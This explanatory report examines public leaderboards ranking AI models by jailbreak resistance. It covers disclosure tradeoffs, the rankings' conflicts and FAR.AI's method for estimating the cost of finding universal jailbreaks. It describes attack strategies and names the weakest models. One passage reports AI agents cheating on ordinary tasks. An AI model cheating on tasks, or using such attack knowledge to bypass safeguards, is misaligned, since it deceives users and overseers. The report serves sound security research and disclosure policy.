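# Publishing Live Rankings of Which AI Models Can Be Jailbroken: Effects on Fixes and on Attackers

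## What a jailbreak ranking tells the public

A jailbreak ranking is a public list that orders AI models by how easily people can bypass their safeguards. A live ranking covers currently available models, and its publisher updates it as new ones come out. Before such lists existed, buyers and officials mostly had to rely on the company that made a model to learn how well it resisted misuse. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), companies usually compared a new model with their own previous one. That comparison shows whether the model has improved, but not how it ranks against competitors' models.

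Anyone who runs such a ranking has to decide how much to reveal. In July 2026 FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, California, finished testing how well four leading models resisted requests for help with weapons and cyberattacks. The testers jailbroke two of them for under $300 each. They found no reliable jailbreak for the other two, and estimated that an attacker using the same method would have to spend more than $14,000. FAR.AI could have told only the companies, announced that some leading models were weak without naming them, published the names and costs, or published the attacks themselves. Each option gives some help both to the engineers who can fix the weak models and to people who want to exploit those models before they are fixed.

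### The terms

Safeguards are the technical measures a developer (the company that makes an AI model) uses to stop the model from giving dangerous help. In a harmless example, a bakery chain puts a chatbot on its website and wants it never to give away the recipes. The developer can train the model to decline such questions, which is called refusal training. It can also add a filter that scans each incoming question, another that scans each outgoing answer, and a monitor that checks the model's reasoning before the customer sees a reply. A jailbreak is an input that gets the chatbot to reveal a recipe despite these safeguards.

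Some jailbreaks work for only one request, while a universal jailbreak can be reused for many. Suppose a bakery's chatbot is meant to keep 40 recipes secret. A customer with a universal jailbreak can change the name of the bread, keep the rest of the wording, and get most of the recipes. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of forbidden requests on which an attack gets real help. A reply that agrees to the request but gives no useful information doesn't count as real help. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, the technical report behind FAR.AI's ranking, call a jailbreak universal when its attack success rate passes 75% in at least one domain of misuse, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. By that threshold, a wording that gets 34 of the 40 recipes would count, with a rate of 85%, but one that gets 20 would not.

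The cost to jailbreak is the estimated money that an attacker with a given toolkit spends to find one universal jailbreak. If each wording costs $2 to test and one in 50 is universal, the cost is about $100. Timm and colleagues warn that their figures assume an attacker who has FAR.AI's tools. For anyone else, the figures show which model is harder to break and by roughly how much, but not how much money it would take.

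It also matters whether the developer hosts the model or lets anyone download it. People reach a hosted model only through its developer's servers. If the bakery's developer learns on Monday of a wording that jailbreaks the chatbot, it can change a filter, and the wording may fail for every customer by Tuesday. Anyone can download the files of an open-weight model. If the bakery had given away copies of its chatbot, each copy would keep reciting recipes on its owner's computer, and the owner could also remove the filters. Drawing on tests at the UK AI Security Institute, Xander Davies estimated in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

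### How much a publisher can reveal

A ranking can disclose anything from a bare warning to a usable attack. The table shows what four kinds of reader gain from each additional piece of information.

| What the public learns | Developer | Buyer | Regulator | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some model is weak | Little; each can suppose it is a competitor's | A reason to ask questions | A case for general rules | Almost nothing new |
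| Which model | Pressure from customers and rivals | A basis for choosing | A company to question | Where to try first |
| In which domain, at what cost | Where to put engineers, and a number to improve | Whether the weakness touches the buyer's own use | Where to spend a testing budget | Whether an attempt is worth making |
| Which class of technique | A family of attacks to defend against | A question to put to the developer | Material for a minimum standard | A shorter search |
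| The working prompt | A test case for the repair | Very little | Proof, if the regulator has testers | The attack itself |

The industry consortium MLCommons gave only a general warning when it released version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark. It tested 39 systems and reported, without naming them, that none had earned a security grade better than "Good". MLCommons acknowledged that its automatic graders still made too many errors for high-stakes decisions, which is a sound reason to withhold names, and it planned to identify systems in version 1.0. Attackers gained almost nothing from the anonymous results, since the existence of weak models was public knowledge. Davies reported a few months before FAR.AI's tests that every leading system could still be broken.

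Naming the model changes more, and software security offers a close precedent. In July 2025, Project Zero, Google's team for finding flaws in widely used software, began announcing each flaw within about a week of reporting it to the vendor. The team discloses the vendor, the product and the dates but withholds all technical details. Tim Willis (2025), writing for the team, calls the announcement "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". In its published answers to common questions, Google Project Zero (2019) argues that all complex software contains flaws, so an attacker who hears that one exists in a certain product learns little of use.

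That argument applies only partly to jailbreak rankings. It depends on the announcement being unsurprising, but a ranking is worth publishing because models differ. When one model costs under $300 to break and another more than $14,000, a reader with bad intentions learns which one to avoid. 0DIN's *LLM Security Rankings* opens with the question "Which LLM is the most vulnerable?", which would interest both buyers and attackers. The buyers' interest is real, and Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduced a safety index that includes a jailbreak test, lists helping users and decision-makers choose a model among its aims.

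In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) liked the added pressure that Project Zero's new policy put on vendors, but thought that naming a product without saying how severe the flaw was could cause needless panic. He added that Google is not neutral, since it benefits when the public loses confidence in a competitor's product. A ranking that publishes scores addresses the complaint about severity but gives attackers more information. The complaint about neutrality applies to any publisher with a stake in the companies it ranks. Readers of FAR.AI's ranking should know that the organization tests models before release for many leading developers.

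A breakdown by domain helps a developer because safeguards can be strong in one domain and weak in another. Timm and colleagues found that none of one model's universal jailbreaks in biology worked on its successor, which did no better in the other four domains. A single overall score would have hidden that difference. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that one attempt breaks the safeguards of each of 54 models, separately for chemical and biological misuse, and keeps the test items private. FAR.AI proposes that regulators use such figures to aim a limited testing budget or to set a condition for public purchasing. The breakdown is equally convenient for attackers, who can go straight to the results for their own domain. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, said in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that the group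 chose its domains to match different kinds of attacker, since people who write ransomware are seldom the people who build bombs.

Defenders' and attackers' interests overlap most in the class of technique a jailbreak uses. Timm and colleagues note that developers patch exact prompts once these circulate widely, but the underlying mechanism still works when reworded. Knowing the class therefore stays useful for longer than knowing any one prompt, both to developers defending against the whole class and to attackers who would otherwise have to guess. FAR.AI's own tests give a rough idea of how much such knowledge helps an attacker. Against the weakest model, 63 of 1,000 random combinations of known techniques (about 6%) proved universal, compared with 385 of 500 combinations (77%) picked by an experienced tester. A published list of technique classes would convey only part of that tester's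 skill, so the difference is better read as an upper range for the effect of publishing the list.

With the working prompt, an attacker needs no skill. The prompt may not work for long on a hosted model, but *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) calls it unsafe to post a powerful jailbreak openly, because people could collect dangerous information before the patch arrives. On an open-weight model, no patch can reach the copies people have already downloaded.

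Publishers can also give different readers different amounts of detail. FAR.AI removed operational details from its public report and sent the full version to the leading companies beforehand. Government bodies, AI safety institutes, developers and established security researchers can request the full version. Once a developer has the prompt privately, public release has to be justified by benefits a private report cannot provide, which are pressure from customers, an informed choice for buyers and a common basis for rules. A public report can provide these benefits without including the prompt.

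### Dual-use information, and telling the maker first

Information is dual-use when it helps people both protect a system and attack it. In AI safety the term more often describes requests, such as a chemistry question that a student or a poisoner might ask, but here it describes the contents of the ranking. *Information Hazards*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), distinguishes three hazards that fit the levels in the table. A data hazard is a risk from specific data, such as a blueprint or a working prompt. An idea hazard is a risk from a general idea, such as a class of technique, even without a detailed specification. An attention hazard arises when someone draws notice to a potent fact, even one already public. A list of names and scores is mostly an attention hazard, since any attacker with some patience could test the models alone. Bostrom observed that the better defenders focus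 on their greatest weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions become to an adversary. He also warned that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire, because an adversary who notices the concealment may infer that the secret is valuable.

Software security researchers handle dual-use findings through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker first and publishes after a fix or an agreed deadline. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has handled reports of software flaws since 1988, describes the aim as reducing the adversary's advantage while the maker works on a remedy. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC normally publishes 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists; Project Zero allows 90. The deadline exists because finders who see no responsible route to publication often go public on their own to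 pressure the vendor into acting. CERT/CC's *Embargo Principles* require the period of silence before publication, called an embargo, to have a definite end date, and recommend that it last between a few days and a few months. They also distinguish an embargo from a non-disclosure agreement, which is a binding contract. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and four partner bodies, says that long embargoes do not necessarily reduce risk, because attackers may find the same flaw independently. Disclosure practice is less settled for jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that OpenAI and Anthropic, in their reward programmes for weapons-related jailbreaks, bind researchers to silence with no end date.

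### Two hypotheses

Supporters and opponents of publishing make claims about different quantities, and it helps to state each claim in a testable form.

The first claim is that publicity shortens time to fix, the number of days between a maker learning of a flaw and the flaw no longer working. A fair test would take jailbreaks of similar severity on hosted models, report all of them privately, and publish the model's standing in only some of the cases. If the publicised flaws stop working no sooner than the others, the claim is wrong. Every case needs the private report because Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that companies can usually implement a fix once they know of a jailbreak, and the effect of knowing could otherwise be mistaken for the effect of publicity. Such a record can be kept without secret data. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* (2025), a running public list, shows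 a Windows flaw that Microsoft fixed in 8 days in October 2026 and a graphics flaw that took another vendor 101 days. A complication specific to rankings is that blocking one prompt may leave the model just as easy to break with the next, so the tester should also record how long it takes until the same search finds no jailbreak.

The opposing claim is that publicity increases successful misuse by directing attackers to weak models. FAR.AI's announcement describes the mechanism, although FAR.AI offers it as a reason to raise the weakest safeguards. An attacker whom one model refuses will probably try several others, and may find a weak one before giving up or being noticed. A ranking could shorten that search. If it does, successful misuse across all models should rise after publication by more than the existing trend, mainly on the models and domains that scored badly. If attackers simply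 move from one model to another and succeed no more often than before, the named developer faces more misuse but the public is no worse off. If misuse rises evenly everywhere, the cause is more likely to be something else, such as more capable models. This claim is much harder to test than the first, because successful attackers rarely report themselves.

The two claims are compatible. Suppose that misuse of a flaw runs at a steady rate *r* until the fix arrives after *T* days, so that the total harm is about *r* × *T*. Publicity may raise *r* and lower *T* together, and it reduces the total only if *r* grows by a smaller factor than *T* shrinks. In an invented example, cutting the wait from 60 days to 30 reduces the total harm as long as the rate of misuse less than doubles. This calculation leaves out differences in severity and the benefit to buyers who switch to a safer model, but it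 shows why the level of detail matters so much. An anonymous warning barely changes either quantity. A public prompt raises *r* sharply and can do little to shorten *T* when the developer already has the prompt. The dispute is over the levels in between, from the model's name to the class of technique. For an open-weight model, publicity can improve only the next release, because pressure can't shorten *T* for copies that people have already downloaded.

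## The rankings now published and how much each reveals

Six organizations currently rank named AI models by how well they resist jailbreaks: FAR.AI, Gray Swan, Artificial Analysis, 0DIN, MLCommons and F5. MLCommons had promised to name systems and did so in October, when *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) graded eight of them. F5 sells network and application security, and its research group keeps a monthly record, *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (F5 Labs, 2026), in which CASI stands for Comprehensive AI Security Index. PRISM Eval, a French company, published a robustness leaderboard before any of these six, in early 2025, around the time of the AI summit in Paris. It ranked models by the average number of attempts its automated attacker needed to succeed.

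None of the six prints full working prompts beside its scores. Some hobbyist trackers do.

| Ranking | Operator, and ties to the companies ranked | Models named | Unit of the score | Updates | Published and withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Leaderboard, by Timm and colleagues | FAR.AI, a nonprofit that relies on donations; tests models before release for many developers | Four flagship models and three predecessors | Estimated dollars to find one universal jailbreak | As major models ship | Results by domain; withholds operational details |
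| Frontier Hazard Tracker, by Gray Swan | Company that sells testing and protection to leading developers | 54 in the chemical and biological tests | Chance that one attempt breaks the safeguards | With new releases | Results by domain; keeps test items private |
| Safety Index, by Artificial Analysis | Benchmarking company; developed its risk taxonomy with Nvidia and Microsoft | 56 at launch | Refusals of harmful requests, combined with answers to harmless ones | Live page since 1 December 2026 | Uses four public tests and one of its own |
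| LLM Security Rankings, by 0DIN | Security programme that Mozilla launched in 2024; promotes its own feed of exploits | 26 scanned, the weakest first | Share of known exploits that succeed | Continuous | Rates and counts; no exploit text |
| Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0, by Maple and colleagues | Industry consortium; authors include staff of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Nvidia | Eight, all open-weight | Drop in the rate of safe replies under attack, and a grade | By version | Overall result for each system; withholds prompts, code and each system's results by type of harm |
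| CASI, by F5 Labs | Security company that uses its own testing product | The ten safest | Index on which higher is safer | Monthly | Top ten, with remarks on some weaker models |

### Who pays, and who is a customer

FAR.AI states in *We are committed to transparency* that it relies on philanthropic funding for its independence. This funding only partly secures that independence, because FAR.AI also tests unreleased models for developers. A tester who hopes for early access to the next model has a reason to stay on good terms with its developer, whoever pays for the work.

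Of the six, Gray Swan has the closest commercial ties to the companies whose models it ranks. Kahn (2026) reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the Pittsburgh company stress-tests models for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind before release. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI also sponsored the $300,000 in prizes for its autumn contest, in which the public tried to hijack AI agents. Gray Swan's sales page, *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, offers developers findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card", the document that accompanies a new model. The contests also supply attack data for the testing Gray Swan sells. In *Research-First AI Security*, the company credits its products to threat intelligence from more than 23,000 contestants.

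Gray Swan has published bad results for a customer despite these ties. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) covered the tracker's launch on 1 December 2026 and highlighted a test of whether AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of scenarios, against 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. However, the seven best results all went to OpenAI and Anthropic, which are also customers. The scores alone can't show whether this reflects favouritism or, more simply, that those two companies spent more on the problem. Gray Swan publishes an independence policy, a change log and a way to report errors, all of which help outsiders check its work. The change log shows that on 2 December Gray Swan added results for an Nvidia model under the label "Gray Swan Cygnet", so at least one entry carries the operator's own brand.

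Companies that make models influenced what the Artificial Analysis index measures. Industry partners identified the harms that concerned them most, and the first version concentrates on those. Nvidia and Microsoft helped develop the accompanying taxonomy of risks, with support from a larger group that includes the model makers AI21, Reflection and NAVER. Gray Swan is also in that group, and the five "general risks" on its tracker closely match the taxonomy's five areas. Agreement between the two rankings about a model is therefore somewhat weaker evidence than agreement between two groups that had never worked together.

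Staff of model-making companies helped write the MLCommons ranking, but a selection rule limits their discretion. Maple and colleagues took the most downloaded open-weight chat models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, with at most one per company in each of two size classes. They left out hosted models for this release, partly because the terms of service for such models may forbid adversarial testing. This seriously limits any ranking whose publisher follows the rules. Leaving out hosted models also means that MLCommons, the most cautious of the six publishers, names only models that no one can patch once people have downloaded them.

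0DIN and F5 have a different incentive, because both use their rankings to promote security products. 0DIN advertises "the largest researcher-validated exploit feed on the internet", and F5 runs its tests with a product called F5 AI Red-Team. A company that sells protection gains when customers believe that models are easy to break. An alarming score from such a company therefore deserves extra scrutiny, as does an excellent score that a developer receives from its own contractor.

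### Where the models stood

Each ranking covers different models on a different date, and the date sometimes matters a good deal. FAR.AI's launch standings, by Timm and colleagues, are from the week of 13 July 2026. Grok 4.5 came out weakest, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol yielded no universal jailbreak. By late November, all four developers had newer models on other rankings, so buyers and attackers who consult the July results now are mostly reading about older models.

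Gray Swan has the most recent figures. GPT-6.2 Astra, which it added on 17 November, was jailbroken in 1.4% of single attempts to get help with chemical weapons and 2.9% of those for biological weapons. The rates for Gemini 4 Neon, added a day later, were 5.7% and 6.2%.

Gray Swan's November competition, Hazard Hunt, ran from the 16th to the 27th and produced a separate ranking. The 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages and broke a model's safeguards 157,308 times, or on 2.8% of attempts. Only 1,179 of them, about a quarter, succeeded at least once. The ranking covers 24 models, though Gray Swan says 26 were tested. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest to break, at 0.3% of attempts, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest, at 11.4%. An attacker's success rate per message was therefore almost 40 times higher against the easiest model than against the hardest.

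On 10 September, 0DIN listed GPT-5.4 as the most vulnerable model, with 492 successes in 1,385 probes (36%). Grok 4.20 followed at 34%, then Gemini 3.5 Flash at 18%, GPT-5 mini at 17% and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 14%. The average across all 26 models was 7.2%. 0DIN also ranks model families over the previous six months, and in that ranking Grok came first and GPT fifth. Meta's Scout and Maverick topped the family list in late July, but neither was in the top five by September. With 40 scans spread over 26 models, most models can have had only one or two, so one new scan can move an entry a long way up or down the list.

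By contrast, F5 Labs' newest table, online on 23 November, ranked Claude Sonnet 5 first at 98.00, then Claude Haiku 5.5 at 94.61, Grok 4.7 at 93.31 and GPT-5.4 at 93.21. Six of the ten models listed were Anthropic's.

Across the eight systems MLCommons tested, jailbreaks raised the rate of unsafe replies from 11.08% to 18.65%. The rate rose by about 21 percentage points on average for the three smaller models, which implies almost no average change for the five larger ones. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe replies under attack. Maple and colleagues suggest that these models may have refused because they recognised the form of a jailbreak, though they also consider errors by the automatic grader as a possible explanation. They call the difference between small and large models tentative because eight systems are too few to settle it.

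### What an attacker could take from each

FAR.AI's public report gives the number of universal jailbreaks and an estimated cost for each model in each domain, and it describes in general terms the kinds of technique that FAR.AI combined. FAR.AI redacted the details that would show a reader what to type. One chart shows how much individual techniques help but identifies them only by number, and the two printed transcripts of jailbroken replies are abridged.

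Timm and colleagues sent frontier companies the unredacted report early so that they could correct factual errors and improve their safeguards, and privately gave the affected developers the full transcripts. Officials, developers and researchers may now request the unredacted version by submitting a form with their name, organization and intended use.

Gray Swan reveals about as much as FAR.AI on where models are weak, but less on how to attack them. It keeps its test items private mainly because a model trained on them could learn to pass the test without becoming safer. Contestants in its public competitions don't know which models they are attacking until the results name them. For anyone worried about target lists, naming the models afterward is an advantage over FAR.AI's order, because contestants can't single out a model for its reputation. Gray Swan keeps the 157,308 successful attacks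 from November to itself, and it draws on its competitions for the attacks in its tests.

0DIN lists the weakest models first. Its site also lets visitors pick any two models and see how many exploits they share that work more than 80% of the time. A developer can use this to see whether a competitor's problem is probably its own too, and an attacker with an exploit that works on one model can see whether it is worth trying on the other.

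F5's tables list only the ten safest models, which gives buyers what they need without leading attackers to the weakest model. But anyone who judges the ranking by its tables alone would miss the poor performers that F5 Labs has named in its monthly commentary. In March 2026 it gave a score of 37.56 for GLM-5, a capable and cheap model, and in April it mentioned that Grok 3 had once scored 17.94. One commentary from October 2025 also explained how a newly added attack worked.

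MLCommons gives each system an overall grade and score, but reports results for weapons, hate and self-harm only as averages across all eight systems. Readers can see which system is weakest overall and that attacks involving weapons questions often succeed, but not which system is weakest against those attacks.

### Why the rankings contradict one another

GPT-5.4 was the most vulnerable model on 0DIN's list in September and the fourth safest on F5's in November. Four of the five most vulnerable models on 0DIN's list have been among F5's ten safest at some point: GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. F5 ranked Haiku 4.5 safest in April, May and June.

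Differences in the attacks probably explain much of this. 0DIN tests with exploits that people discovered and submitted, and it rejects 83% of submissions, so each probe it uses has already worked somewhere. F5 Labs describes its index as a measure of resistance to common attacks, and a model that resists those can still fall to more inventive ones. 0DIN also doesn't run the same set of probes on every model. It ran 1,683 on Gemini 3.5 Flash and 1,385 on GPT-5.4, so even their order relative to each other is a little uncertain.

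The number of messages in an attack also affects how often it succeeds. In Cisco's *Proprietary problems*, a comparison of 15 models, 2.74% of single-message attacks succeeded against GPT-5.4, while attacks that continued over several messages succeeded about nine times as often, at 24.68%. The effect varied by model. Gemini 3 Pro's rate rose by more than 54 percentage points in the longer attacks, while all three of Amazon's Nova models resisted them better than single messages. Two correct rankings, one based on single messages and the other on conversations, would therefore put these models in different orders.

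The rankings also differ in which harms they test. FAR.AI tests only weapons and cyberattacks. Maple and colleagues object that this leaves out harms such as hate, self-harm and non-violent crime, which come up in ordinary use of a general-purpose chatbot. Their own benchmark covers eleven kinds of harm, including defamation and intellectual property. The choice of harms can completely change a model's result. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in tests that began in the week of 29 June, while F5 scored the same model at 65.35 in early June, the second-lowest figure in its top ten. Both results can be true if OpenAI put its best safeguards around weapons and cyberattacks, and Timm and colleagues write that developers have worked hardest on biological weapons and offensive cybersecurity. A hospital that wants a chatbot for patients would learn more from the broader test, while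 an official concerned with terrorism would learn more from the narrower one.

The rankings also count different kinds of attacker success. Gray Swan counts single successes. If each attempt had an independent 1.4% chance, a person who made 50 attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. At 5.7%, 12 attempts would give about the same odds. FAR.AI counts only universal jailbreaks, which are much harder to find, and a model can occasionally leak an answer even if no one has found a universal jailbreak for it.

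The judges, which are usually AI models themselves, apply different definitions of a successful attack. Maple and colleagues found three in the research literature. Some studies count any reply that does not explicitly refuse, some require a real attempt at an answer, and some require a reply that achieves the harmful aim. A polite but vague and useless reply counts as a success under the first definition but not the third. The index from Artificial Analysis also deducts points when a model refuses harmless requests, so a developer that tightened its safeguards could rise on the other rankings and fall on this one.

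Finally, two testers may report the same model name but have tested different things. Artificial Analysis tests hosted models through their developers' own services, with the filters in place, but runs open-weight models itself without any filters, because a determined attacker would do the same. Results for a single hosted model can also vary with its settings. Cisco found that switching on the reasoning mode of Grok 4.1 Fast lowered the success rate of multi-message attacks by 44.83 percentage points. When Grok 4.20 scored 89.61 on F5's index in spring, far above the old Grok 3, F5 Labs could not tell whether the model had changed permanently or its developer had rewritten the standing instructions it receives before each conversation.

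These contradictions make a single ranking a less reliable target list than it appears. An attacker who believes 0DIN would start with GPT-5.4, while one who believes F5 would avoid it. But the contradictions also make a ranking less useful to buyers and a weaker basis for criticizing a developer.

It also makes it hard to see whether publicity has led to repairs. F5's record is the longest of the six, with monthly tables back to October 2025, but its scores can apparently change when the model has not. Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, scored 92.37 in May 2026, 77.58 in June, 81.13 in July and 93.18 in August. The released files of an open-weight model stay the same, so the 15-point swing most likely came from F5's attacks, its judge or its way of running the model. F5 Labs nevertheless described the June drop as a decline in the Qwen family.

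GPT-5.5 gained 13 points between June and July, which F5 called the most dramatic improvement of the month. In the same tables, F5's measure of the model's general capability rose by 12 points, while it fell for every other model in both top tens, and the model's cost figure nearly tripled, so F5 probably ran GPT-5.5 at a different setting in July. A plainer fault in the archive is that the CASI table for February 2026 is identical to the one for April. Someone who used these tables to show that a public score had pushed a developer to act could easily mistake F5's own changes for the developer's.

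## How to produce a score that compares models fairly

A score compares models fairly when every model is tested with the same harmful requests, the same attacks and the same judge, at similar settings and about the same time. Any difference in the scores should then come from the safeguards. FAR.AI came close to this in its July test and published enough detail for outsiders to check most of the steps.

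### The harmful requests

FAR.AI assembled 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. In each domain, half the requests are technical and don't mention any bad intention, while the other half are less technical but plainly malicious.

The technical half of the requests was harder to write, because a model hasn't clearly failed if it answers a question an honest chemist might ask. Timm and colleagues had a jailbroken open-weight model draft 15 requests for each of 30 subtopics. They revised these to remove innocent readings and kept six per subtopic, and two outside specialists then rated each one. The specialists partly disagreed about chemistry and explosives, where dangerous procedures overlap with ordinary industrial ones.

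Two checks reduce this worry. FAR.AI asked all four models whether each request was harmful, and only one of the 1,440 ratings was "harmless" (a blocked question counted as "harmful"). It also sent each request ten times with no jailbreak. Claude Fable 5 never gave real help, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro each helped with one request, and Grok 4.5 helped with 15. Any ranking needs this baseline, because otherwise answers that the model would have given anyway count as successes for the attack.

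### The attacks and the three rounds

FAR.AI built its attacks from 67 components, most of them adapted from public sources. The components can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways, so FAR.AI sampled 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced tester put together another 500. The random set is the better basis for comparing models because it doesn't depend on one tester's skill or on which models that tester knows well.

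Running all 1,500 combinations on all 360 requests against four models would have taken more than two million prompts. FAR.AI therefore used three rounds and scored each domain separately:

| Round | Requests per domain | Successes needed to continue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 24 new ones | 12 |
| 3 | All 72 | 54 (75%), which makes the combination a universal jailbreak |

The first round uses 60,000 prompts per model instead of 540,000 and loses few good attacks. A combination that works 75% of the time has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least four times out of eight, compared with about 0.5% for one that works 10% of the time. In the last round, a combination that works on all 36 requests of one kind must also work on at least 18 of the other kind to pass, so an attack that only disguises bad intentions can't pass.

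FAR.AI ran most models at or near their highest reasoning setting, which generally makes them harder to jailbreak, but ran Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at a medium setting in the first round. If anything, this put the two strongest models at a disadvantage, so it can't explain why they came out ahead. FAR.AI also tested the models at slightly different times, Gemini 3.1 Pro in the week of 29 June and the other three in the week of 13 July.

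### How far to trust the judges

No team could read several hundred thousand replies, so FAR.AI used three automated judges. One scores how fully the reply complies, another whether it addresses the request, and a third how much of a prepared list of harmful details it contains. A reply counts as a success only if it scores at least 0.75 on the first two and 0.5 on the last. All three run on the same small OpenAI model, so they may well make the same mistakes.

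To measure the errors, five members of FAR.AI's testing team labelled 600 replies by hand. The judges wrongly flagged 8 of the 354 replies that gave no real help (2.3%) and missed 58 of the 246 that did (23.6%). Missed successes matter a good deal when the pass mark is 75%. If an attack truly works on a share *p* of requests, and the judges make errors at these average rates, its measured success rate is

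0.764 × *p* + 0.023 × (1 − *p*).

An attack has to work on about 98% of requests for its measured success rate to reach the 75% threshold. One that worked on 90% of requests would have a measured rate of only 69% and miss the threshold, so FAR.AI's counts of universal jailbreaks are probably too low.

In biology the judges missed 20 of 60 successes. At that rate, even an attack that always worked would score only 67%, too low to count as a universal jailbreak. But the same test found ten universal jailbreaks in biology for the older Grok 4.3, so the judges presumably miss fewer of the full, detailed replies that the strongest attacks produce. Even so, finding no universal jailbreaks in biology is weaker evidence of good safeguards than finding none in cyber, where the judges missed only 11% of successes.

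Judge error affects the comparison between models less. The miss rate was 24.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 23.0% for Grok 4.3, so it can't explain much of the difference between them. FAR.AI could not measure a miss rate for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, because the final labels showed no real jailbreaks among the 200 replies it drew at random from those models.

Those final labels came after a blind review of only the 84 replies on which people and judges had disagreed. The labellers had at first marked five of the GPT-5.5 replies as jailbroken, and the judges had marked none of those five. Reviewers who saw neither the first label nor the judges' verdict decided that none of the five was a jailbreak. The review raised agreement from 86% to 89%, but it could not catch replies that people and judges had both mislabelled. Anyone repeating the exercise should also review a sample of the replies on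 which the two agreed.

### What the test found

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The order of the models isn't explained by chance in which random combinations were drawn. The 95% intervals are about 50 to 80 for Grok's 63 and about 11 to 28 for Gemini's 18. The expert's combinations were strongest on the same models and in the same domains as the random ones. Across the ten pairings of the two weak models with the five domains, the rank correlation between the two sets was 0.93. A publisher who can't afford an expert could therefore get the order about right with random combinations.

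A separate test by F5 matches FAR.AI's results at the two ends of the list. *Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* (2026) reports F5's own results for August, in which Claude Fable 5 entered at the top for security and Grok 4.5 at the bottom. F5 tested different attacks and harms, so the match is some evidence that these placements don't depend only on FAR.AI's choice of tests.

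### From counts to dollars

FAR.AI uses two cost measures, which readers can easily confuse. The headline figures are averages, calculated as the money spent testing a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. For random combinations, the average was $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In cyber alone, Grok's average was $24.

An attacker needs only one jailbreak, so the technical report's appendix estimates the cost of finding the first. The imagined attacker takes combinations in random order and tries each on a few requests. The attacker drops the weak ones, tests the rest thoroughly, and stops at the first that proves reliable. In words, the expected cost is the price of one request, times the requests spent on each combination, times the number of combinations tried, times a correction for near-duplicates. In symbols, slightly simplified from Timm and colleagues,

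cost = *c* × [*k* + *s* × (*K* − *k*)] × (*N* / *W*) × *D*.

Here *c* is the average price of one request, *k* is the number of requests in the quick screen (8), *s* is the share of combinations that pass that screen, and *K* is the number of requests in the thorough test (103). *N* is the number of combinations in the pool, and *W* is the number expected to pass both tests, so the attacker tries *N* / *W* combinations on average. *D* is the correction for near-duplicates.

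Suppose a request costs 2 cents and 10% of combinations pass the screen. The attacker sends an average of 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 requests per combination, which cost 35 cents. If 20 combinations in a pool of 1,000 would pass both tests, the attacker tries 50 on average, for a total of $17.50. A near-duplicate correction of 2 doubles the estimate to $35.

The correction depends on how many components the successful combinations share. When *n* successes count equally and their average overlap is *q*, the correction is 1 + (*n* − 1) × *q*. For ten successes, it is 1 if they have nothing in common, 2.8 if they overlap by 20% on average, and 10 if they are identical.

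This correction may not belong in a cost estimate. Someone who draws at random from a pool with 20 good combinations in 1,000 will need the same number of draws on average whether or not the 20 resemble one another, so *D* raises the estimate above what the imagined attacker would spend. *D* does give some idea of how many separate weaknesses the developer has to fix, and a publisher could report it separately.

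### Why the thorough test uses 103 requests

A combination that succeeds on six of eight requests may just have been lucky. Timm and colleagues chose the size of the thorough test by limiting two kinds of error. A combination that truly works only 75% of the time should have at most a 5% chance of being accepted as better than that, and one that works 85% of the time should have at least an 80% chance of passing. The standard formula is

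*K* = [(*z*₁ × √(*t*(1 − *t*)) + *z*₂ × √((*t* + *d*)(1 − *t* − *d*))) / *d*]²,

where *t* is the 75% bar, *d* is the 10-point margin, and *z*₁ and *z*₂ are the values from the normal distribution that correspond to 5% and 80%, namely 1.645 and 0.842. The two terms in the numerator come to 0.712 and 0.301. Their sum divided by 0.10 is 10.13, and the square of that is 102.6, which rounds up to 103.

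Smaller differences take many more requests to detect. The attacker would need 441 requests per combination to tell 75% from 80%, but only 21 to tell 75% from 95%.

FAR.AI's cost formula sets the pass mark too low, which needs correcting before anyone copies the method. The formula counts 78 successes out of 103 as a pass (75% of 103, rounded up), but the two error limits require a mark of about 85. With a mark of 78, a combination that works exactly 75% of the time would pass nearly half the time. The mistake affects every model in the same way, so it probably changes the dollar figures more than the order of the models.

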